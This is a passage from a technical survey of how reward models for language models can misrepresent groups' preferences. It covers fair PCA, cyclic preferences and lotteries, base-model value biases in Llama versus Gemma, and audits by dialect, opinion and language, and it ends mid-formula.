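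### The distinctions that disappear first

Research on principal component analysis (PCA) shows how compression can discard one group's distinctions before another's. PCA compresses data by keeping only the directions in which the data vary most, which minimizes the average squared error in reconstructing the original data.

In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) applied PCA to a standard collection of face photographs. The reconstructions were less accurate for women than for men even when the researchers sampled both equally often, so balancing the data isn't always enough to equalize accuracy.

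Suppose that nine tenths of the responses used to train a reward model are in standard English and differ only in formality, with a variance of 1. The other tenth are in a dialect and differ only in how strongly they use it, with a variance of 4. Both groups have the same average on each feature. In the pooled data, formality has a variance of 0.9 and dialect strength has a variance of 0.4, so PCA with one dimension keeps formality. All the dialect responses then have the same representation, and a reward head can't represent any preference among them. PCA would keep dialect strength instead only if its variance among the dialect responses were above 9.

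Samadi and colleagues measure each group's loss as its reconstruction error minus the error of the best representation of the same size for that group alone. Raw error would be a poor guide because some groups' data are harder to compress than others'. Fair PCA minimizes the larger of the two groups' losses, and Samadi and colleagues prove that its solution makes the two losses equal. In the dialect example, the fair direction mixes the two features and serves neither group well. Each group has a loss of 0.8, and the overall error doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

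A second dimension would remove both losses. The paper's title refers to a general result of this kind, which is that for two groups, an efficient algorithm finds a representation that does as well as the best fair one while using at most one more dimension. *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (2019) showed that two groups don't need the extra dimension. It also proved that the exact problem is NP-hard when the number of groups can grow, even for a single dimension.

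Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila (2025), in *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time*, later made the method easier to use by choosing the directions in sequence, so a developer can shorten the representation without recomputing it. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, their version made the errors for women and men more equal, with a similar overall error.

Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the worst-served group's loss. Under certain conditions, a small penalty reduces that loss in proportion to $\lambda$ but raises the overall error only in proportion to $\lambda^2$, so the first improvements add very little overall error. When the conditions fail, as in the dialect example, a small penalty changes nothing. There, the representation keeps only formality until $\lambda$ reaches 0.125, then switches to the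 fair direction.

The larger group sometimes loses more than the smaller one. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) searches for the division of a dataset that produces the largest gap in reconstruction loss. In the division it found, the larger group had the higher loss at several dimensions. Fair PCA then reduced the gap by more than 94%.

These results carry over to reward models only by analogy. Base models such as Llama and Gemma learn their representations by predicting text, and we have no reason to expect them to discard exactly what PCA would. Fair PCA also protects reconstruction accuracy rather than anyone's preferences. A reconstruction of a group's texts could be almost perfect and still lose the one small difference that the group's members care about.

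### Models that can represent a cycle

The agreement cost exists only because the model has to give each response a single number. A pairwise preference model instead takes two responses and directly predicts what share of people prefer the first. With a flexible enough model, the agreement cost disappears and only the embedding loss remains. Changing the output can't remove that loss, because the model still predicts 50% when two responses have the same vector.

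*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a general preference model, which gives each response a vector instead of a score. It compares two responses with a function $s$ that changes sign when they swap places, so $s(y,y') = -s(y',y)$. In two dimensions, such a function is

$$s(v,w) = v_1w_2 - v_2w_1,$$

which is positive when $w$ lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from $v$. Three vectors of length 0.89, spaced evenly around a circle, give $s = \log 2$ for A over B, B over C and C over A. The logistic function turns each of these into two thirds, which fits the cycle exactly.

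The paper tested general preference models on cyclic comparisons built from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, with Gemma-2B-it as the base model. A scalar reward model can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, and the general preference models learned patterns that the scalar model could not. Because the researchers constructed these cycles, the test doesn't measure how often real annotators produce them.

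*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a transitive part, which a score can represent, and a cyclic part. For the 100 annotators, the log-odds of the three majorities are 0.71 for A over B, 0.99 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. Subtracting the average, 0.70, from each leaves gaps that sum to zero around the loop, with A and B almost level and C about 0.3 below them. An ordinary score can represent only these gaps, so it loses the 0.70, which is most of what the votes contain. Keeping both parts would at least show a developer that the ranking rests on a small share of the evidence.

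### From a cycle to an answer

A language model has to produce some answer even if the preference model records a cycle. In that case, the maximal lotteries method, which selected blue in the example with five people and three colours, picks a response at random with suitable probabilities. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a way to train a language model by having it compete against other versions of itself to produce the response that the preference model favours. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution of this game is a maximal lottery.

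For the 100 annotators, the maximal lottery produces A 46% of the time, B 20% and C 34%. Against this mixture, each response wins half the time on average. An ordinary reward model would rank A first by a tiny margin, and strong optimization would then produce A almost every time. If the three groups were the same size, the lottery would produce each response a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that standard training would in that case favour whichever response scored slightly higher by chance.

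Maximal lotteries are also unaffected by exact copies of a response. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the result, however similar they are, because annotators may consistently prefer one to the other. A coarser representation could fix this by merging the near-copies, but it would also erase that preference.

### What lotteries do for minorities

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* presents the random mixture as better suited to diverse preferences. In its example, three groups of roughly equal size each have a different favourite. The random mixture gives each favourite a probability of about a third, whereas a reward model would lead to just one of them.

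A lottery mixes responses in this way only when no response beats all the others. If one does, it gets all the probability. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest case, a population split almost evenly between two responses. With a 51–49 split, the majority's response gets 100% of the probability, so replacing the score with a lottery doesn't help the minority.

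Even when there is a cycle, the probabilities needn't match the group sizes. Jonas's 33 people get their favourite, B, 20% of the time, while Tess's 27 get theirs, C, 34% of the time. Kim and colleagues prove that neither Borda nor maximal lotteries can guarantee every group's favourite even a fixed fraction of its proportional share.

Random dictatorship does guarantee the full share. It picks a person at random and returns their favourite, so A, B and C would get 40%, 33% and 27%. Pairwise data isn't always enough to apply this rule, because populations with different favourites can produce identical pairwise shares. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which group sizes are consistent with the data and aim for proportionality within those limits.

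Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to each alternative, so the share whose favourite is A can't exceed the smallest share A wins against any rival, which is 40%. The same rule limits B to 33% and C to 27%. Since these limits add up to 100%, each group must be exactly as large as its limit, and the pairwise data determine all three sizes. In other cases they determine much less. If all three pairs split evenly, each response could be the favourite of anywhere from nobody to half the population.

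This version of proportionality counts only first choices, so it gives no credit to a compromise that everyone ranks second and doesn't protect against a response that most people find unacceptable. It also gives everyone the same lottery, so a member of Tess's group still receives a response other than C 73% of the time. Kim and colleagues offer an adjustable version that lets the developer decide how much of the minority's share to give up in moving from proportional shares towards the response that wins every majority vote.

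## Llama and Gemma as base models for the same preference data

Two base models that distinguish between the same responses can still produce reward models that rank them differently, because preference data only adjust a model that pretraining has already shaped. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by comparing reward models built on Meta's Llama family of open models with ones built on Google's Gemma family.

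### Scoring every one-word answer

Their method, exhaustive token search, comes from an earlier paper, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). A token is a word or word fragment that a language model processes as one unit. The researchers scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the tokens by score. This took about 128,000 scores for a Llama-based model and 256,000 for a Gemma-based one. Because the search covers every token, it is certain to find the highest-scoring one, unlike a search through sampled answers.

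The researchers applied the method to ten high-ranking open models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six based on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. In one pair that the same developer trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "freedom".

Across all ten models, the base model alone explained 27% of the variance in how closely any two models' rankings agreed. Most of that effect disappeared when the 2025 analysis also included each model's position on the leaderboard. Size also complicates the comparison, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

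### Freedom and love

The 2026 paper replaced individual examples with two word lists that psychologists compiled and validated. The Big Two dictionary covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). The researchers expanded its word stems into 963 words and tested the ten released models on the 162 nouns among them. The second list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2, has words for authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

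They used 54 prompts, 27 to ask for the best thing and 27 to ask for the worst. Each set combined three adjectives (such as "best" and "greatest"), three endings (such as "ever" and "in the world") and three ways of requesting a single word. The prompts therefore test whether the result holds under rewording, but only for these two questions.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The effect sizes (Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) were 0.40 to 0.43, which the researchers call medium. The two families overlap a good deal. If both groups' results follow normal distributions with the same spread, a random result from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61%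 of the time.

The difference is easier to see among the ten highest-scoring tokens, which matter most when a developer trains a language model towards high scores:

| Average number in the top ten | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Communion words | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agency words | 0 | 2.33 |

Even the Llama-based models have more communion words than agency words at the top, so they favour agency only by comparison with Gemma.

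The results for moral foundations are harder to interpret. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words related to authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words related to care, loyalty and sanctity higher. If these rankings reflected approval, they should reverse when the question is about the worst thing, but only the ranking for care clearly did. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher for both questions. Some of the differences may therefore come from a general tendency to score certain words highly. The 2025 paper similarly found that most of the ten models scored common words higher, even as answers about the worst thing.

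### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited the difference from their base models, it should also appear in the probabilities that the base models assign to words. Christian and colleagues checked this with 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern as the reward models, both before and after instruction tuning.

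The researchers also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. Ideal RLHF reweights a base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ by the exponential factor described earlier:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the training and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms recovers the reward from the two models, up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. The same calculation works for any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, giving the implicit reward

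$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}.$$

This is the reward that would turn the first model into the second. With Gemma first and Llama second, it is positive for answers that Llama is more likely to give than Gemma is.

Tokens that neither model would ever produce can dominate this ratio. If a meaningless fragment has a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama, its implicit reward is 6.9. A word that rises from 10% to 60% gets only 1.8. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, $p$ and $q$:

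$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The fragment's score then falls to about 0.000003, while the word's is 0.63. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten authority words, such as "duty" and "obedience". When the prompts matched the fine-tuning format, the ten highest-scoring tokens were those ten words.

Of the 85,517 tokens compared between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a Markdown formatting mark. The researchers then compared each of seven Llama 3 models with each of three Gemma 2 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, usually by more when the models were larger. This may only be because larger models put more of their probability on one answer, which would widen the gap in this measure. Llama's ten highest-scoring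 tokens in the first comparison also weren't all about agency. They included "Friend" and "Har", which could be the start of "Harmony".

### Training on identical data

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Every run used the Bradley-Terry loss, two passes through the data and the same settings. The researchers trained on either the roughly 77,000 comparisons in Skywork v0.2 or samples of different sizes from Unified Feedback, a separate collection. During the Skywork runs, they saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on it.

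The gap was widest at the start of training. As it narrowed, the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision". About a third of the way through training, the rankings of both kinds of words settled and the gap stopped narrowing.

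| Base models | Comparisons | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrower than at the start, but still open |
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Mitigated only with about 100,000 or more |
| Qwen against Llama or Gemma | Up to 106,000 | Did not close |
| Llama and Gemma, released GRMs | More than 630,000 | Still large |

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, from Alibaba, led to an even stronger tilt towards communion than Gemma did. In the Skywork run, the gap between it and the other two models didn't narrow and may have widened.

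The released models in the last row, called Generalizable Reward Models (GRMs), were trained differently. Their developers kept the base model's original output layer and added a regularizer that preserves its ability to generate text. That may also preserve the base model's tilt, though the comparison doesn't isolate the regularizer's effect. The two models that first showed the contrast between "love" and "freedom" were also GRMs.

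The controlled runs used LoRA, and full fine-tuning might remove more of the difference. Runs with more data also had more training steps, about 13,000 for the largest sample and 1,600 for the smallest, so the extra comparisons may not explain all of the benefit. The researchers also appear to have trained only one model per setting, so some differences between runs may be due to chance.

### How the same votes can produce different winners

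Llama and Gemma received the same comparisons, so a different majority in the data can't explain why the two models differ. An inability to express the preferences doesn't seem to explain it either, since more data brought the models closer. The remaining possibility is that the data gave too little weight to what they disagree on to override what each base model already contained.

The approximation used earlier for early stopping shows how that could happen. Suppose a positive weight favours communion over agency. If the weight starts at $w_s$ and the data would eventually bring it to $w_0$, then after training time $t$ it is

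$$w(t) = w_0 + (w_s-w_0)\,e^{-s^2t/4},$$

where $s^2$ is again the variance of the feature difference. Let one model start at 1 and the other at −1, and let 60% of annotators prefer the answer about communion, so that $w_0$ is 0.41.

If every comparison contrasts the two kinds of answer, $s^2$ is 1. Once training has covered 83% of the distance, the weights are 0.51 and 0.17, and both models' rankings match the majority's. If only 4% of comparisons contain the contrast, the same amount of training leaves the weights at 0.96 and −0.90. The second model still ranks agency first, against the 60% majority, even though its hypothesis class contains the correct weight.

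In a real reward model, the head usually starts from random weights, so the tilt must come from the base model's vectors. Gemma's vector for "love" might resemble its vectors for answers that annotators reward in other comparisons. Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

Some evidence suggests that preference data rarely contrast values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) examined two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The chosen and rejected responses took nearly the same positions on topics such as immigration and differed mostly in style, such as length or tone. If the Skywork and Unified Feedback data are similar, annotators said little about agency and communion, and the reward model's preferences on these values came largely from its base model.

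### Do full responses show the same effect?

People rarely ask a chatbot for one word, and a reward model's training data contain few such answers. The 2025 paper also searched for longer high-scoring responses by repeatedly swapping tokens. For one Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring short sequences contained "LIFE" and "LOVE", which fits the one-word results. But many of the longer sequences were ungrammatical, so they are weak evidence of how the model ranks ordinary answers.

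The base model does matter in experiments with ordinary answers, though these don't measure values. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared reward models built on base models pretrained with different random seeds. Two such models picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpfulness. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed substantially more often.

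In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same data, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Within each size class, the best base model scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench than the Llama 3 model. In the controlled runs of *RewardBench 2*, the base model affected mathematics scores far more than the preference data did, but the choice of data clearly affected safety and factuality scores.

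Reward models also differ in how they score long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older model based on DeBERTa favoured long correct answers, while several newer models penalized them. The newer models were also trained on data designed to remove the preference for length, so the base model may not be the cause of the difference.

A bias in one popular base model could affect many reward models. In December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench were built on Llama 3 models, according to Ahrabian and colleagues. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 all date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of value words with later generations.

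### From value words to people

A preference for "freedom" over "love" isn't specific to any particular group. If half the annotators would answer "freedom" and half "love", a Llama-based model might score the first half's answer higher and a Gemma-based model the second half's. But Christian and colleagues didn't ask the annotators for their answers, so they can't say whose answer either model scores lower. Audits that compare scores with real groups' opinions or dialects test this more directly.

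The 2025 paper compared the ten reward models with human judgments from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. The data covered about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users, but didn't include which user made each choice. Agreement between a reward model's ranking and the human ranking averaged 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.55 between pairs of reward models.

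One of the largest disagreements between the website's users and the reward models was over "Black people", which users ranked around 203rd among more than 7,000 items and the models ranked 6,591st on average. Terms for minority groups also appeared near the bottom of the token rankings for both Llama-based and Gemma-based models. Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses in training data. If so, changing the base model would not be enough to fix the low rankings.

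### What reaches the language model

An inherited tilt matters most if it carries over to the language model that a developer trains with the reward model. Christian and colleagues expect it to, because the families differ in their highest-scoring tokens, but they didn't train a language model on those scores. Researchers could settle the question by training the same language model separately with each of two matched reward models and comparing the results, but no published study appears to have done this.

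Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets, using either DPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. They then gave the models situations such as a friend asking about a disappointing cake, and inferred from each model's choice of words how it weighed accuracy against kindness. Qwen gave accuracy more weight than Llama did with both datasets and both methods. The datasets moved both models in the expected directions, but the models did not converge.

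But all the PPO runs used the same reward model, so the lasting difference came from the language models' starting points. The results also don't fully match those from the word lists. Reward models built on Qwen leaned most strongly towards communion words, yet as a language model Qwen generally gave kindness less weight than Llama did. This may be because the two studies used different sizes of Qwen, or because a score for words like "love" is a poor guide to how a model treats people.

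In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction datasets of two language models and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. The pattern held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

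Other traits depend more on later training. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on example conversations and measured their positions on contested topics. Both families became more neutral after training on one dataset and more supportive after training on another. Further training on ordinary preference data changed these positions little.

Bhatia and colleagues then built preference data in which the two responses in each comparison took opposite sides. The supportive response won every comparison in one version of the data and lost every comparison in the other. DPO shifted the models' positions, but PPO barely did. They attribute PPO's small effect to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. A reward model that favors one side may therefore have little effect on a language model trained under a strong penalty.

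But the penalty also preserves the language model's bias, and developers have a practical reason to choose a reward model that shares it. In the PPO experiments in *RewardBench 2*, performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the language model came from different base models. Using the same base model for both can strengthen a bias. If a language model is three times as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and the reward model scores "freedom" higher by 1, ideal training with $\beta=1$ makes "freedom" about eight times as likely.

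## Audits of released reward models by dialect and by opinion

Two audits from 2025 tested whether released reward models favour some groups over others. One compared scores for the same texts in two dialects, and the other compared scores for survey answers with the answers different groups gave.

### The same replies in two dialects

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They compared AAL with White Mainstream English (WME), often called standard American English. Twelve of the models had an ordinary reward head, and the other five were DPO models, which score a response by how much more likely training has made it.

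The researchers took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse reply, and converted all the texts to AAL with two sets of rules. One set changes grammar, for example by dropping "is", and the other changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. AAL speakers had checked both sets. They gave texts converted with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural. The researchers also used 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly AAL tweets and their WME versions.

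| Test | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the better reply | Converted by rules | All 17 models were less accurate in AAL, by 1 to 7 points (average 4); the drop was significant for 12 |
| Scoring matched texts | Converted by rules | All 17 scored WME higher, with effect sizes of 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Scoring matched texts | Written by people | 6 scored WME higher, 9 scored AAL higher, 2 showed no significant difference |
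| Replying to an AAL prompt | Converted by rules | All 17 scored the WME reply higher, with effect sizes of 0.34 to 0.85 |

The human-written pairs greatly weaken the evidence of a general bias against AAL, although they are tweets, which have no prompt and look little like a chatbot's replies. But the rules also make mistakes. They turned the "types" in "types of financial crimes" into "tops" and "manage" into "manned", and a reward model should score garbled words lower. The way a model computes its score may also matter, because the three strongest preferences for human-written AAL all came from DPO models.

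The cause of the lost accuracy is also unclear. Some of the drop may come from a penalty on AAL wording rather than from a failure to interpret the prompt. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. A model correctly scored the refusal above the reply "1234" in WME, but it reversed the order in AAL, where the rules had rewritten the refusal and left "1234" as it was. Of the eight failures that Mire and colleagues list, three have a wrong answer that the rules didn't change.

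A language model trained on these scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in WME. Whether that harms them depends on which dialect they want the model to use. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

### Turning scores into opinions

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew Research surveys of Americans. The reward model scores every answer $c$ to a question $q$, and a softmax function turns the scores into shares:

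$$D_M(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}.$$

Elle then compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For answers with a natural order, such as "very good" to "very bad", the distance between two distributions is the Wasserstein distance $W$. $W$ is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how many steps they move. With $N$ possible answers, the alignment on a question is $1 - W/(N-1)$, so 1 is a perfect match.

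Suppose a question has four ordered answers and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and 0. A softmax converts these scores to shares of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. A group that mostly agrees, splitting 70–20–5–5, has an alignment of 0.94 with the model, while a divided group that splits 20–30–30–20 has an alignment of 0.71.

How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on which model it was. Elle also used PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models and their feedback. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 for the Beaver reward model to 0.93 for one based on Pythia-6.9B.

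The order of the groups varied much less. On OpinionQA, the models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 and those who chose "Other" as their political party also ranked well. Some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked worse.

The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67. Within single attributes, it was 0.91 for income, 0.83 for political party and 0.80 for age, but only 0.42 for education and 0.30 for ethnicity. For US citizenship it was 0.05, because five models ranked one of the two groups higher and two ranked the other higher. The order was less stable on PRISM, where the correlations by attribute ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

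Elle also tried to steer the models by naming a group in the prompt. One version described a person from the group, another told the model to answer as a member, and a third gave a survey question and a member's answer to it. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the groups better without the added text. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), which ran about 166,000 evaluations with value profiles based on the World Values Survey, also reports significant limitations.

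The hypothesis class allows steering because the prompt is part of the input, so even a model with one output can score the same answer differently after different descriptions. A likelier reason for poor steering is that ordinary preference data contain few comparisons in which such a description changes which answer people prefer.

### Why the same groups rank well

The order of the groups is similar across the seven models, even though they range from a small DeBERTa model to one with 13 billion parameters. If architecture decided which groups a reward model matches, the order should vary more. The similarity suggests a cause the models share, such as overlapping preference data, similar annotators or pretraining on much the same web text. Elle's audit doesn't separate the effects of these possible causes.

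The models were also all measured the same way, which could by itself produce similar ranks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 language models and randomized the order of the answer choices. With the order randomized, the models' answers tended towards an even spread, whatever their size or pretraining data. Every model therefore looked most representative of the groups whose own answers were spread most evenly.

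The same thing can happen with reward scores. In the four-answer example, a reward model that gives every answer the same score has an alignment of 0.97 with the divided group and 0.65 with the united one. The effect can also occur when the scores differ. Halving the example's original scores to 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 raises the divided group's alignment to 0.85 and lowers the united group's to 0.80. The divided group then has the higher alignment, although the model still ranks the answers in the same order.

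This could explain why people at the political extremes rank badly, since they probably agree with one another more than other groups do. Elle doesn't report a simple check, which would be to rank the groups by how evenly their answers are spread and see how much of the models' ranking remains unexplained. So the stable ranks are decent evidence against architecture as the main cause, but weaker evidence that shared training data favour particular groups.

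### Newer models, other languages and other countries

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave ten newer reward models the same reasoning problems in AAL and standard English, each followed by the same correct answer. The models scored the answer higher after standard English for problems about algorithms, and higher after AAL for problems about logic and planning. All the effects were small (0.25 or less), and every model favoured AAL on some topics and standard English on others. In one pair of models from the same developer, the average gap went from 0.41 in favour of standard English to 0.19 in favour of AAL after instruction tuning.

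These results conflict with a general penalty on AAL, but they don't directly contradict the earlier audit, because only the prompt changes dialect here. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only score differences between replies to the same prompt, so preference data don't determine whether an answer should score higher after an AAL prompt than after a WME one. Any gap is a by-product of the base model and the training procedure. The gap is harmless when a developer only ranks replies to one prompt, but it matters when the developer applies the same threshold to scores from different prompts.

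Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, measured such gaps by scoring professionally translated prompts and replies in 23 languages with four reward models. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher (rank correlation −0.81), and English scored lowest. A Llama-based Skywork model picked the better reply in 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones, but with the same score threshold for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English replies and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

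A group that is rare in the data doesn't always get low scores. Zhou and colleagues found higher average scores in languages where the base model was less certain about the text. Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because within a single language, less predictable replies to chat prompts usually scored lower.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found a similar shift in Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model that supplied the scores for *Rufus-Air*. The model gave identical replies higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. It also scored replies higher when they were tailored to the prompt's demographic details. This is more worrying for training because it affects the ranking of replies to a single prompt.

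Comparisons by country avoid the problem of different prompts because they test whether the model predicts people's actual choices. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), one general reward model predicted 69% of choices by Canadian participants in PRISM but 52% of those by Mexican participants, which is barely better than chance. None of the five other training methods exceeded 53.3% for Mexico. The samples may be small, since countries needed only 20 respondents to be included. Mexican participants may also have agreed less with one another, in which case no single score could predict their choices well.

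Reward models seem to share some stereotype biases but not others. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found that 12 of 16 reward models preferred sentences with gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite. But when only the gendered wording changed, six models leaned towards male versions, four towards female ones and six neither way. Across a wider set of 24 models, the base model's family predicted how well a model avoided racial and religious stereotypes better than its RewardBench score did. Models in the same family often also share preference data, so this doesn't isolate the base model's effect.

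Reward models for image generators have related problems. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Bias at the End of the Score* that optimizing images for these models' scores disproportionately sexualized female subjects and reduced demographic diversity.

### Three explanations for a low score

If a reward model scores replies in African American Language (AAL) lower, there are at least three possible reasons. The representation may not distinguish the dialect from careless writing, the annotators may have preferred White Mainstream English, or the training data may have contained too little AAL for the model to learn how people judge it. Each needs a different remedy, and an audit of a finished model usually can't distinguish between them.

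Suppose annotators prefer a careful reply to a careless one 80% of the time, but would split evenly between a reply in African American Language (AAL) and its White Mainstream English (WME) version. The training data contain no AAL. If the representation has a single feature for nonstandard spelling, which is 1 for both careless replies and AAL, its fitted weight is $-\log 4$, about −1.39. The model then predicts that 80% of annotators would prefer the WME version, when only half would.

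Suppose the representation also has a second feature that is 1 only for AAL. Without any AAL in the data, that feature's weight stays at its starting value. If that value is zero, the model makes the same wrong prediction.

The two cases give different results only after the developer adds comparisons between AAL and WME and retrains. With two features, the second weight rises to 1.39 and cancels the penalty on AAL, so the cause was missing data. With one feature, the cause is the hypothesis class, because a single weight has to fit both kinds of comparison. If they are equally common, the model predicts 65% for each, so it still penalizes AAL and now penalizes carelessness too little.

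Some evidence favours the two-feature case. Elle trained simple linear classifiers on the internal vectors of nine language models, and the classifiers identified a problem's dialect with at least 99% accuracy. Base models of this kind therefore contain this information, though a reward model might not use it. Writing reasoning problems in AAL also lowered the language models' accuracy by 3.1 points, while random typing errors and translations lowered it by at most 1.2 points. This suggests that these models don't treat AAL simply as noise. Neither dialect audit compared reward scores for AAL replies with scores for misspelled WME replies.

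Annotators' direct preference against AAL seems less likely to be the main cause, because few of them can have seen any AAL to judge. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the public training data for 13 of the models they tested. The average probability of AAL was 0.05 to 0.08, about the same as for RewardBench's original replies (0.06) and far below that of human-written AAL (0.39). Annotators may still have rated informal writing lower in general, and the models may have generalized this penalty to AAL.

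An experiment that separated all three explanations would train copies of one reward model on the same original data plus different additions:

- **More WME comparisons**, to control for the amount of data.
- **Comparisons in which both replies are in AAL.** These teach the model what makes a good AAL reply without any vote on the dialect itself. If accuracy in AAL recovers, the data were missing.
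- **Comparisons between AAL and WME versions**, judged separately by AAL speakers and by people like the original annotators. Their choices would show whether either group prefers WME, and scores for misspelled WME would show whether the representation can tell dialect from carelessness.

Repeating this with a second base model would show how much the choice of base model matters, but nobody appears to have done so. Neither dialect audit trained any reward models, and the controlled comparison of Llama and Gemma tested value words rather than dialects.

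Mire and colleagues' results happen to include two reward models with the same listed preference data, one based on Mistral 7B and one on Gemma 2B. Both lost 2 points of accuracy in AAL, but the preference for converted WME texts was much stronger in the Mistral-based model (1.03 against 0.58). That would fit the loss of accuracy coming from the data and the score gap depending partly on the base model. But the two models also differ in size, and one pair is not enough to confirm this explanation.

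## Reward models with separate weights for users and groups

Personalized reward models score responses separately for each user or group, so in principle they can serve people who want opposite answers to the same prompt. But users still share most of the model, and the shared part limits which preferences the model can represent.

### Shared directions and personal weights

The simplest approach would be to fit a separate linear head for every user. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters produces vectors with 4,096 entries, so each head would have 4,096 weights to learn from perhaps a few dozen comparisons. Low-rank personalization needs far fewer, because it assumes that everyone's taste is a different mixture of the same few ingredients. User $u$'s score is

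$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u,$$

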